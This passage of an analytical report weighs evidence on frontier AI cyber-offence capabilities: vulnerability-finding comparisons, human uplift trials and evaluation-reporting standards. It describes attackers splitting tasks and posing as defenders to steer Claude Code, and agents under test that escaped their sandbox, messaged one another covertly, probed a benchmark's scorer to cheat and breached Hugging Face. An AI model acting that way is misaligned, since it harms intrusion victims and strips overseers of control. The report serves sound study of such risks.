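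Later events cast doubt on Epoch AI's conclusion that earlier AI tools seemed to have found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. By late May the curl project had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities for its next release, more than for any previous one. Some may have been fixed before the Mythos scan or added to the code after it, but curl clearly still contained flaws that AI-assisted researchers could find. The security company AISLE found six of 18 vulnerabilities that curl disclosed soon afterwards, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

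The scan is therefore good evidence that a single pass with Mythos Preview had no overwhelming advantage over other tools on well-tested code. It is weak evidence about the most the model could find, because it was one scan with one set of instructions, and another person might have used the model better. Stenberg wanted more scans with Mythos and other models.

The results on false positives are also mixed. Epoch AI cites curl as evidence that Mythos Preview produces few of them. Stenberg found barely any among the roughly 20 ordinary bugs in the report, but three of its five claimed vulnerabilities were false. The model was better at finding bugs than at judging whether they threatened security.

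### AISLE's test of small open models

AISLE, which sells a system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, made the best-known case that Mythos Preview is not unique. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, tested whether small, cheap models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had presented as Mythos discoveries. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker take over a machine through its file-sharing service.

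Fort gave eight models the faulty function and told them that one of its values came from the network. All eight identified the flaw, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. They did worse on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. That flaw depends on how the computer compares very large numbers, and only one of the eight models explained the whole problem.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AISLE told the models where to look and gave them hints. The objection is sound, because Mythos Preview had to find the FreeBSD function among millions of lines of code, while the models AISLE tested only had to examine it. Fort describes the results as an upper bound on what the models could do without such help, but he argues that a good scanning system would narrow the search in much the same way.

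A reader on X suggested also testing the models on the repaired function. Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. The models reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Three of the models called both versions vulnerable every time, so their answers could not be used to tell which version was safe.

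False alarms matter much more in a whole codebase, where almost all the code is safe. Suppose that one function in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that a model reports every real flaw but also flags a share f of the safe functions. The probability that a flagged function is really faulty is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999f).

If the false-alarm rate f is 12/18, only about 0.15% of alarms are real, or one real flaw for every 666 false alarms. The false-alarm rate for ordinary functions is probably lower, because the repaired function closely resembles the faulty one and Fort's prompt may have made the models more likely to report flaws. But f would have to be about 0.1% for even half of the alarms to be real.

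Fort responded to the main objection with a second study, *System Over Model*. He built a simple scanner in which a cheap model describes each file, looks for flaws in it and then reviews its own findings several times. Six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the whole 1,653-line file, and reported it in only one of 18 runs on the repaired file.

Three models took part in both studies, so their results show the scanner's effect more clearly. Given only the function, they found the flaw in 9 of 9 runs and raised 4 false alarms in 9 runs on the repaired code. Given the whole file and the review process, they found it in 6 of 9 runs and raised 1 false alarm in 9. The scanner reduced false alarms but caused the models to miss the flaw more often. The second study's figures include only false alarms about this flaw, so the scanner may have raised others.

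Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. He examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team was investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. Model usage for the weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

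This is much better evidence than the first study. It shows that a weak model can find new flaws in a large codebase if a system points it at every file and a more capable reviewer checks the results. It doesn't show that the model finds as many flaws as Mythos Preview, or equally serious ones. Fort gives no overall false-positive rate, and he expects the scanner to miss most of the flaws that AISLE's commercial system has found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

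### Why the evidence is firmer for exploit development

An evaluator can compare models at exploit development by giving each one the same known flaw and the same number of attempts. The exploit either runs the attacker's code or fails, so grading needs little human judgement. ExploitBench and the Firefox 147 test both use known flaws, and Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of earlier models on both.

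Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so nobody can calculate what share of them a model found. The first tool to search a program also finds the easiest flaws, leaving harder ones for later tools. A fair test would give each model the same budget and the same code, which no tool had searched before, and have experts check every report.

Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that the best models hadn't already saturated, and considered Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz test the closest to one. In this test, models have to find flaws and try to exploit them, and they earn some credit for causing a crash. Mythos 5 caused a crash 80% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%. This suggests that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.8 at discovery too, although Anthropic ran the test itself and the test partly measures exploitation.

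XBOW (2026) tested Mythos and GPT-5.5 and found GPT-5.5 more efficient at discovering vulnerabilities. But XBOW published this result while announcing that its product now used GPT-5.5.

The FreeBSD flaw shows the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it. An attack that wrote a login key to the disk needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 300 at a time. Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 network requests. When Fort described the size limit to the small models and asked for a solution, none proposed this. Three suggested other ways around the limit, including a much shorter attack, but he did not test them. He accepts that Mythos may be distinctly better at this kind of invention. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second attempt to reproduce Anthropic's findings with available models, which also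 left open the possibility that Mythos is better at building exploits.

Better exploit development can also improve discovery. If a model can turn a suspected flaw into a working attack, it has proved that the flaw is real, and nobody has to spend hours checking whether the report is false. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovery is mainly that it reports fewer false positives and judges severity better. This is plausible, though the five claims about curl show that the model does not always check its findings so thoroughly.

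### The interests behind demonstrations and verdicts

XBOW and AISLE both sell systems built around other companies' models, so they benefit from the view that the system matters more than the model. Fort later promoted his company's product in a post called *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. The post compares publicly credited discoveries, and he acknowledges that Anthropic may have others that it can't yet disclose. Such a comparison understates the ability of a company that has recently found many flaws that haven't been fixed yet.

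Anthropic also benefits from the belief that its model is uniquely powerful, and Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing". That motive doesn't make the claims false, and Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model. OpenAI had the opposite incentive with GPT-5, because a rating below High let it release the model without the safeguards that a High rating requires. Yet it later applied those safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without proof that they were necessary.

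Stenberg and Heelan had less to gain commercially, but Stenberg admits that he takes criticism of curl personally. He has since published the full Mythos report, so readers can check his account. Fort also published the false alarms on repaired code, even though they weakened his original argument. Results like these, and flaws that software maintainers have confirmed, deserve more weight than either company's general claims.

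On this evidence, Anthropic had good grounds for treating Mythos Preview's exploit skills as a major advance. The model also found real flaws, but the evidence doesn't show how many more it could find than other models with the same budget. Axios reported that the US government shut down access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, then allowed Anthropic to offer it again to a small group of approved organisations. Such limits may keep attackers from using the model that is best at developing exploits, but they can't prevent attackers from searching for flaws with the cheaper models that already find them.

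## Human trials and attacks observed in the world

The flaws software maintainers have confirmed show that models can help skilled people search code, but not how much better an attacker does with a model than without one. Researchers can measure this uplift directly by giving people the same attack tasks and letting only some of them use a model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call such experiments human uplift studies and note that they increasingly inform decisions about releasing and governing AI.

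Most of the human trials are randomised controlled trials. Participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the model, so the two groups should be about equally skilled at the start, and a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. In Meta's 2024 trial, every participant instead got the model in the second hour, so any improvement could have come from the model, from practice, or from both.

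### RAND's trial with 157 people

AISI commissioned RAND, a non-profit research institute, to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants were novices or people with technical skills, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Only half could use AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

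Participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated uplift for complete attacks was generally not statistically significant.

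An uplift of 18 points would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size cannot measure it precisely. Suppose that each group had 39 novices, and that 41% finished the easiest chain without AI and 59% with it. The 95% interval for the difference would be

18 ± 1.96 × √(2 × 0.41 × 0.59 / 39) × 100 ≈ 18 ± 22 percentage points,

or from −4 to 40. At these completion rates, the researchers would have needed nearly 120 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point effect. The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain estimates.

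The results on the harder chains are more informative because almost everyone in the control group failed, so a model that turned novices into competent attackers would have made an obvious difference. The models of 2025 made no such difference when people used them as chatbots for up to eight hours, though they may still have helped people get further before failing.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, but did not make them better at every later step. Such help could lead more people to attempt attacks without helping many of them succeed.

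Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Comparing only those who finished can also mislead. Suppose one novice takes two hours without a model and one hour with it, while another fails without it and takes five hours with it. Both benefit, yet the average time of those who finish rises from two hours to three.

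The trial measured how much help people got from models with safeguards in place. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. An attacker with a jailbreak or an open-weight model might have got more help. OpenAI bases its ratings on versions with reduced refusals, so the trial and the ratings would differ in this respect even if they covered the same model.

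### RAND's retest with AI agents

The trial was out of date within a month of its publication. In June 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful cyber knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

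The researchers concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now complete tasks that almost all participants had failed a few months earlier. That is a reasonable inference, but the retest included no novices, who would still have to avoid refusals and recognise when something had gone wrong. The retest also used newer models and had an agent do the work, whereas participants in the trial had carried out the attacks themselves. It therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

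In at least one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money and made the run easier than one on a fresh target. Sperisen and colleagues point out that real attackers could benefit in the same way if a victim only partly cleans up after a break-in.

The challenges were also easier than AISI's 32-step network, where Opus 4.6 completed only 16 steps on average. The challenges had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues regard such tests as close to saturation and recommend adding people who can detect and counter an attack.

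### Competitions and smaller studies

Hack The Box collected data on many more people in its 72-hour NeuroGrid competition. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that the analysis covered 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

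The narrowing gap fits RAND's tentative finding that novices gain more from AI. But the competition did not randomly assign teams to use AI. Teams that can set up an AI agent may be more skilled or more committed than those that can't, which would inflate the apparent benefit. Help Net Security calls the results possibly the largest "controlled dataset" of their kind, but the competition controlled only the tasks and not which teams used AI.

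Two smaller academic studies looked more closely at how people work with AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gave 41 competitors an AI assistant, recorded their conversations with it and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice using AI and compared the novice's results with those of entrants to a national competition. Both designs can show where people get stuck or what they ask for, but they cannot isolate uplift as a randomised trial can, because neither study had a comparable group working without AI.

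### Measured uplift and expert judgement

Irregular judged that GPT-5.5 gives significant uplift to novices and moderately skilled attackers, while RAND's trial found little clear uplift. The two findings are compatible because GPT-5.5 came out after the trial ended. The trial did include GPT-5. Irregular's verdict on that model was much milder, which is consistent with most participants failing the harder chains.

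XBOW's agent used GPT-5 to break into live systems in August 2025. Participants in RAND's trial had some of the same technology, but only as chatbots, so the trial understated what an attacker with a good agent could have achieved even then.

No published trial with human participants has tested Irregular's judgement of GPT-5.5. The retest makes the judgement more plausible, because weaker models could already do whole tasks for the user. RAND's trial is also too old to cover Claude Mythos Preview, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or GPT-6 Astra, so its null results are no reason to doubt later verdicts on these models.

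### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

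The attackers built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical tasks, which looked harmless on their own. They told Claude they worked for security companies and were running defensive tests. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted through stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

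Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. No person could have typed instructions that fast, so the speed is good evidence of automation. The percentage is harder to interpret because Anthropic did not say whether it had counted time, actions or decisions. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time spent on that stage could be anywhere from under 1% to 14%.

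Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the group's use of Claude, so the estimate also leaves out any preparation or hacking the group did with other tools. Building the framework took skill too, which makes the group very different from RAND's novices. The campaign is therefore evidence that AI can save skilled attackers labour, not that it makes beginners more capable.

Outside analysts complained that they could not check the account. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected, according to CyberScoop, that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article from the University of Melbourne, explains that other organisations use these traces to check whether the same group has attacked them. A consultant quoted by The Stack said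 the report gave no indication of how Anthropic had identified the attackers.

This criticism is justified, because the published evidence consists almost entirely of Anthropic's description, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was powerful and that the company had responded well. But Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings, claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

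Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". Anthropic agreed that the group relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, but considered the use of AI to coordinate them new. The objection is therefore a reason not to treat the campaign as proof of advanced exploit development, but it doesn't undermine the claim that AI reduced the work involved.

Anthropic's earlier test results gave only a rough idea of what to expect. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reported that each had solved just over half of the Cybench tasks at least once. This score measures how many hacking exercises a model can solve, not whether a framework could keep several copies of it working against 30 organisations. When it announced the campaign, Anthropic said its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It had expected them to keep developing, but was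 struck by how quickly they had done so at scale.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evidence is much better than for the espionage campaign because the victim confirmed the attack. According to its technical report, OpenAI found stolen credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after detecting the theft.

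The agents were working on ExploitGym in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out by using previously unknown flaws in a software service inside that environment. They then found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed online and combined them with flaws in the company's systems. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several groups of machines.

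An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, and did not intend to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without its usual safeguards. One of its agents reproduced an exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face worker, but failed to gain wider access. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol than about the research model.

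METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a member of Redwood Research, gives the best outside account of the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had received ExploitGym tasks that were impossible to solve, and they looked for a way to cheat. By sharing what they learned, they reached goals that METR thinks no single agent could have achieved.

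Early accounts, including Fortune (2026) in July, said the agents were trying to get the benchmark's answers. METR concluded a month later that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Either way, they weren't trying to do as much damage as possible, so the incident may not show all they could have done.

METR's investigation had limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long records, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR said it noted any omission important to its conclusions. The number of agents in the attack is an estimate, but the main finding does not depend on the exact number.

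Anthropic disclosed three separate incidents. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) summarises them as cases in which models in an outside company's CTF environment reached the internet and accessed real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described the environment as an offline simulation, but it had a live connection, so unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to break out first. The incidents are evidence that the models could get into some real systems, but weaker evidence of whether they could escape a well-isolated test.

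### Whether earlier verdicts anticipated the break-in

In the spring, AISI had judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. The break-in went further, because the agents gained access to a large online service's live systems on their own. But it did not contradict AISI, which had claimed only what its tests could support and had not tested hardened networks.

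OpenAI's definition of High includes automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and the company had treated its leading models as High since February. It was therefore already preparing for models that could attack real infrastructure. It had not yet rated any model Critical. Whether the break-in met the Critical threshold depends partly on whether Hugging Face's systems count as hardened, which neither investigation established.

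No published assessment covered the internal research model, because developers usually write system cards only for models they release. Outside testers had also mostly examined one agent at a time. A single agent's score can't show what hundreds of agents can do when they share passwords, tools and failed ideas.

The clearest warnings came from inside OpenAI, where agents had used a flaw in the same software service to reach the internet by late May. In late June, other agents gained administrator access to the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, repaired it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents got out again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to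 act on several signs.

Before its agents reached Hugging Face, OpenAI thus had good evidence that they could exploit unknown flaws in a live system. It misjudged the operational risk more than the agents' capability. It expected its isolation and monitoring to contain agents that it was testing because they were good at hacking.

### What observed attacks leave out

The number of known incidents does not show how many went undetected. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens involving agents at the major AI companies, in addition to the Hugging Face attack. That attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, even though it ran the agents and kept their records. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no records with a developer.

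Developers' statistics on misuse have a similar problem. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of cases involving medium- and high-risk actors rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample may not be typical even of the accounts it banned.

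The share of medium- and high-risk accounts can also rise without an increase in the number of dangerous attackers. If 33 of 100 accounts are medium or high risk in the first half, and 33 of 59 in the second, the share rises from 33% to 56%. Low-risk users might have moved to other models, or Anthropic might have become better at spotting complex attacks.

Anthropic's researchers concluded that AI now carries out steps inside a victim's network for less sophisticated actors. They may be right, but records of conversations with a model are an uncertain guide to the user's skill, since an expert may ask a model to do something simple to save time. The espionage campaign used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors did, but it received the maximum risk score of 100 because of how the attackers used an agent to coordinate those techniques.

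GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives an example that seems closer to novice uplift. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords and no second login check. The attacker used credentials stolen in earlier incidents. GAO took the case from industry reports. Attackers have long used ordinary software to try stolen passwords on many machines, so to measure the uplift, investigators would need to know how many of those devices the same person could have broken into without AI.

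## Proposals for reporting cyber results in a comparable form

Evaluators can choose what to publish about their own tests, but so far they have published too little to make comparison easy. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks of many kinds in *Evaluation Cards*. For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers could not check it against anyone else's.

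Reuel and colleagues also checked whether each score came with the minimum details needed to rerun the test. For a simple benchmark, these were the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. For tests of AI agents, they also looked for the software, the plan and the limits of the evaluation. At least one detail was missing for 96.5% of the scores, and none of the agent tests came with a plan or limits. Where a developer and an outsider had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details on average and the developers supplied none.

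These figures may overstate the gap for cyber tests of leading models. The collection takes much of its data from leaderboards and converted log files, so it may lack details that developers published only in system cards. AISI, for example, publishes its token limits.

When several organisations reported the same measure, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, which the 5% cut-off does not account for. On Cybench, which has 40 tasks, a difference of three tasks exceeds the cut-off.

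### The STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests

A detailed standard already exists for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark results in system cards. The criteria cover the threat that a test concerns, how the test was built and graded, how the model's capabilities were elicited, how the model performed, the baseline, and how the results were interpreted.

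For each criterion, a reviewer gives a card half a point for meeting the minimum requirement, one point for meeting a fuller one and nothing otherwise. One minimum requirement, for example, is to state how many tasks the model attempted. If the developer left some out, full credit also requires the original number and an explanation of how the developer chose which tasks to keep. Anthropic would get at least half a point for stating that it ran 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks. Its explanation, "technical reasons", might earn the other half, although readers still wouldn't know whether the missing tasks were the hardest.

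STREAM grades how well a model card reports a test, not how good the test is, so a poor test can get full marks if the card describes it well enough for readers to see its faults. Information published elsewhere doesn't count, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to find all the evidence in one document. They consider a card detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

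They also provide a three-page fill-in-the-blank template. The developer describes the threats, model versions, usual elicitation and overall conclusions once, then completes a separate section for each test. In one sentence of the template, the developer states which results would have led to a higher risk level and whether it registered that interpretation before seeing the results.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card met the minimum for at least one test. No card met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. All three reviewers had helped to write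 STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

One of their examples shows how an unexplained choice of test format can hide progress. OpenAI tested o1 and o3 on multiple-choice virology questions with one correct answer each, and both models scored 59%. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which a model must select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's system card could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when the easier format may no longer have distinguished between the two models.

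### What a cyber version would need

There seems to be no cyber version of STREAM, though McCaslin and colleagues think one would be fairly easy to write. Most of the criteria would carry over unchanged, including those on the threat, the model version, active safeguards, uncertainty and what result would change the verdict. STREAM also has provisions for reporting on AI agents, which cover the number of subtasks, the definition of success, the scaffold, the tools, the test environment and the resource limits.

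A cyber version would also have to cover the agent's starting point, including any source code or description of the flaw it is given. For tests on a simulated network, readers need to know whether the agent starts inside, whether it has any passwords and whether anyone is defending the network.

Evaluators should report the token budget and explain how they count text that the agent rereads, since CAISI gives it a low weight. If the score is still rising as the budget increases, they should report it at several budgets. They should also state whether the agent is told when an answer is wrong and can try again, how they combine attempts, and how they treat runs in which the model cheated. For tests on known flaws, they should compare the date each flaw became public with the model's training cutoff.

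STREAM covers only benchmarks, but the main evidence for OpenAI's ratings of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came from searches for new flaws and expert-led attacks. A report on such work should give the number of programs searched, how much was spent, the number of false reports and any human help. Without these details, readers can't tell how often the model failed. For human trials, McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice, including that researchers explain how they designed the task and how well the participants represent the relevant attackers.

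### Official and industry guidance

NIST's draft AI 800-2 sets out voluntary practices for running and reporting automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented research on the reliability of AI agents. Reliability matters for cyber tests because an agent that succeeds once in ten attempts may still be useful to an attacker.

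The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of institutes with ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (July 2026) builds on the NIST draft, so the two documents are not independent endorsements of the same practices. It advises outside evaluators to record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. It also advises them to keep full logs, say whether safeguards were on, and explain how they combined repeated attempts.

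The document explicitly excludes tests of AI agents, human trials, expert assessments and the interpretation of results. These make up most of the evidence on cyber capability. Many of its practices still apply to agents, but some are hard to follow on a cyber range. For example, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to improve the prompts and settings, and keeping the rest for the final score. An evaluator with only one simulated network has no separate network for the final test.

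Under the guidance, evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but they need not use the same prompts and settings for every model, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Two evaluators can each try to get the best performance from a model and still report comparable results, provided that they describe how they did it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a binding rule. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (others can obtain the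 same result).

METR (2025) drafted a template policy that companies can adapt when following the code. It has sections on qualified testers, adequate resources, rigorous methods, outside assessors and the contents of model reports. But a company could presumably satisfy a rule on reproducibility by letting a regulator or an outside assessor rerun its tests, which would not give the public or rival evaluators the details they need to compare results.

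The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, advises companies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to set out the steps of the attacks that worry them and to update these threat models regularly. The paper also discusses where developers agree on cyber thresholds. If developers described the same attacks in the same terms, readers could compare their conclusions more easily, even if their tests differed.

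The AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber* is a free software package for running cyber tests. One file describes the test and another describes the machines it needs. Evaluators can make variants with different prompts or tools, and check that a task has a solution. This makes it easier for a second group to rerun a test. The package doesn't standardise the budget, the number of attempts or the published report, so two groups could run the same files and still publish scores that readers can't compare.

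| Instrument | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Voluntary | Reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks |
| NIST's draft | Voluntary | Running and reporting automated benchmarks |
| International Network's guidance | Voluntary | Running automated tests and keeping records; not agents |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign; linked to binding law | Quality of evaluations and contents of model reports |
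| Frontier Model Forum's report | Industry advice | Threat models and thresholds |
| Inspect Cyber | Optional software | Building and running cyber tests |

None of these instruments obliges a developer to publish its cyber results in a common form.

### A record for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones

The record below shows what a common form might look like. It combines OpenAI's system card with AISI's posts on GPT-5.5's attempts to take over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. The Wilson intervals were calculated from the published counts.

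| Field | Public information | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Can the model take over a small, weakly defended company network once it has access? | – |
| Evaluator | Government institute, testing by agreement with OpenAI | – |
| Checkpoint | AISI received a launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals | Which one produced each result |
| Refusals | A reduced-refusal version was available | Whether refusals ended any attempts |
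| Scaffold | AISI's own simple agent | Exact version and prompts |
| Budget | 100 million tokens per attempt | – |
| Starting point | Inside the network, without passwords | – |
| Defences | No active defenders and no penalty for alarms | – |
| Attempts | 10 in each document | Whether they are the same 10 |
| Completions | 1, 2 or 3, depending on the document | Why the number changed |
| 95% interval | 2–40%, 6–51% or 11–60% | Which attempts should count |
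| Result that would change the verdict | Blank | Any result named in advance |

The documents describe the network and the budget fairly completely, but are weakest on how the published numbers relate to one another. If AISI ran ten new attempts each time with the same checkpoint and settings, readers can add the results together. GPT-5.5 would then have completed 6 of 30 attempts, or 20%, with an interval of 10–37%. If AISI instead reviewed or continued the same ten attempts, only the latest count is valid, and the interval is 11–60%. If AISI published an identification number for each attempt, readers could tell which case applies without learning anything about the network.

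The blank in the last row is harder to fill because two verdicts depend on the result. AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended networks. Finding that the model had cheated in the completed attempts would undermine that judgement. But even ten completions would not have shown that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the test network is not a hardened target.

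An evaluator who wants to use the network to show inability, as in the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, could choose a limit in advance, such as a success rate below 5%. Ten failures would not be enough to support that claim, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time (0.95^10). The evaluator would need 59 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%. AISI estimated that a full run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 59 runs would cost about $5,000. A developer or a government institute could afford this, but an academic group might not be able to.

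### Leaked tasks

Published tasks may leak into training data, which is a good reason to withhold whole test sets but a weak objection to publishing a record like the one for The Last Ones, which contains no tasks. STREAM calls for an example question, but Reed and colleagues point out that one example carries much less risk than a whole benchmark.

Evaluators can also publish some tasks and hold back others. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends using the private tasks as a control. If the two sets are equally hard and a model scores 80% on the public one and 50% on the private one, leaked answers are a likely reason. It also warns that a large share of the tasks must stay private, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material.

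NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will begin with models that handle both images and text, so it does not yet help compare models' cyber capability.

Several institutes could keep a small, shared set of private cyber tasks and each run the same model on them. If one institute measured 60% and another 45%, they would know that their set-ups differed and could look for the cause. They could not correct the second institute's other scores by adding 15 points, because the effect of a set-up varies from model to model. The tasks would also need regular replacement, because they would have to stay hard enough to separate current models and each institute that held a copy would add to the risk of a leak.

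### Details that could help attackers

Some details of cyber tests are plainly dangerous to publish, such as working jailbreaks, unpatched flaws and prompts that make an agent much better at breaking into systems. But the number of attempts, the token budget and the number of completions give an attacker little help. The danger therefore justifies leaving out some fields, but not most of the fields in the record for GPT-5.5.

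Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests three levels of disclosure. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes would get more sensitive material, and developers would get full details of any weakness in their models. STREAM similarly lets a developer withhold sensitive information without losing points if it shares the information with an independent party, which then confirms in the system card that the work met the standard.

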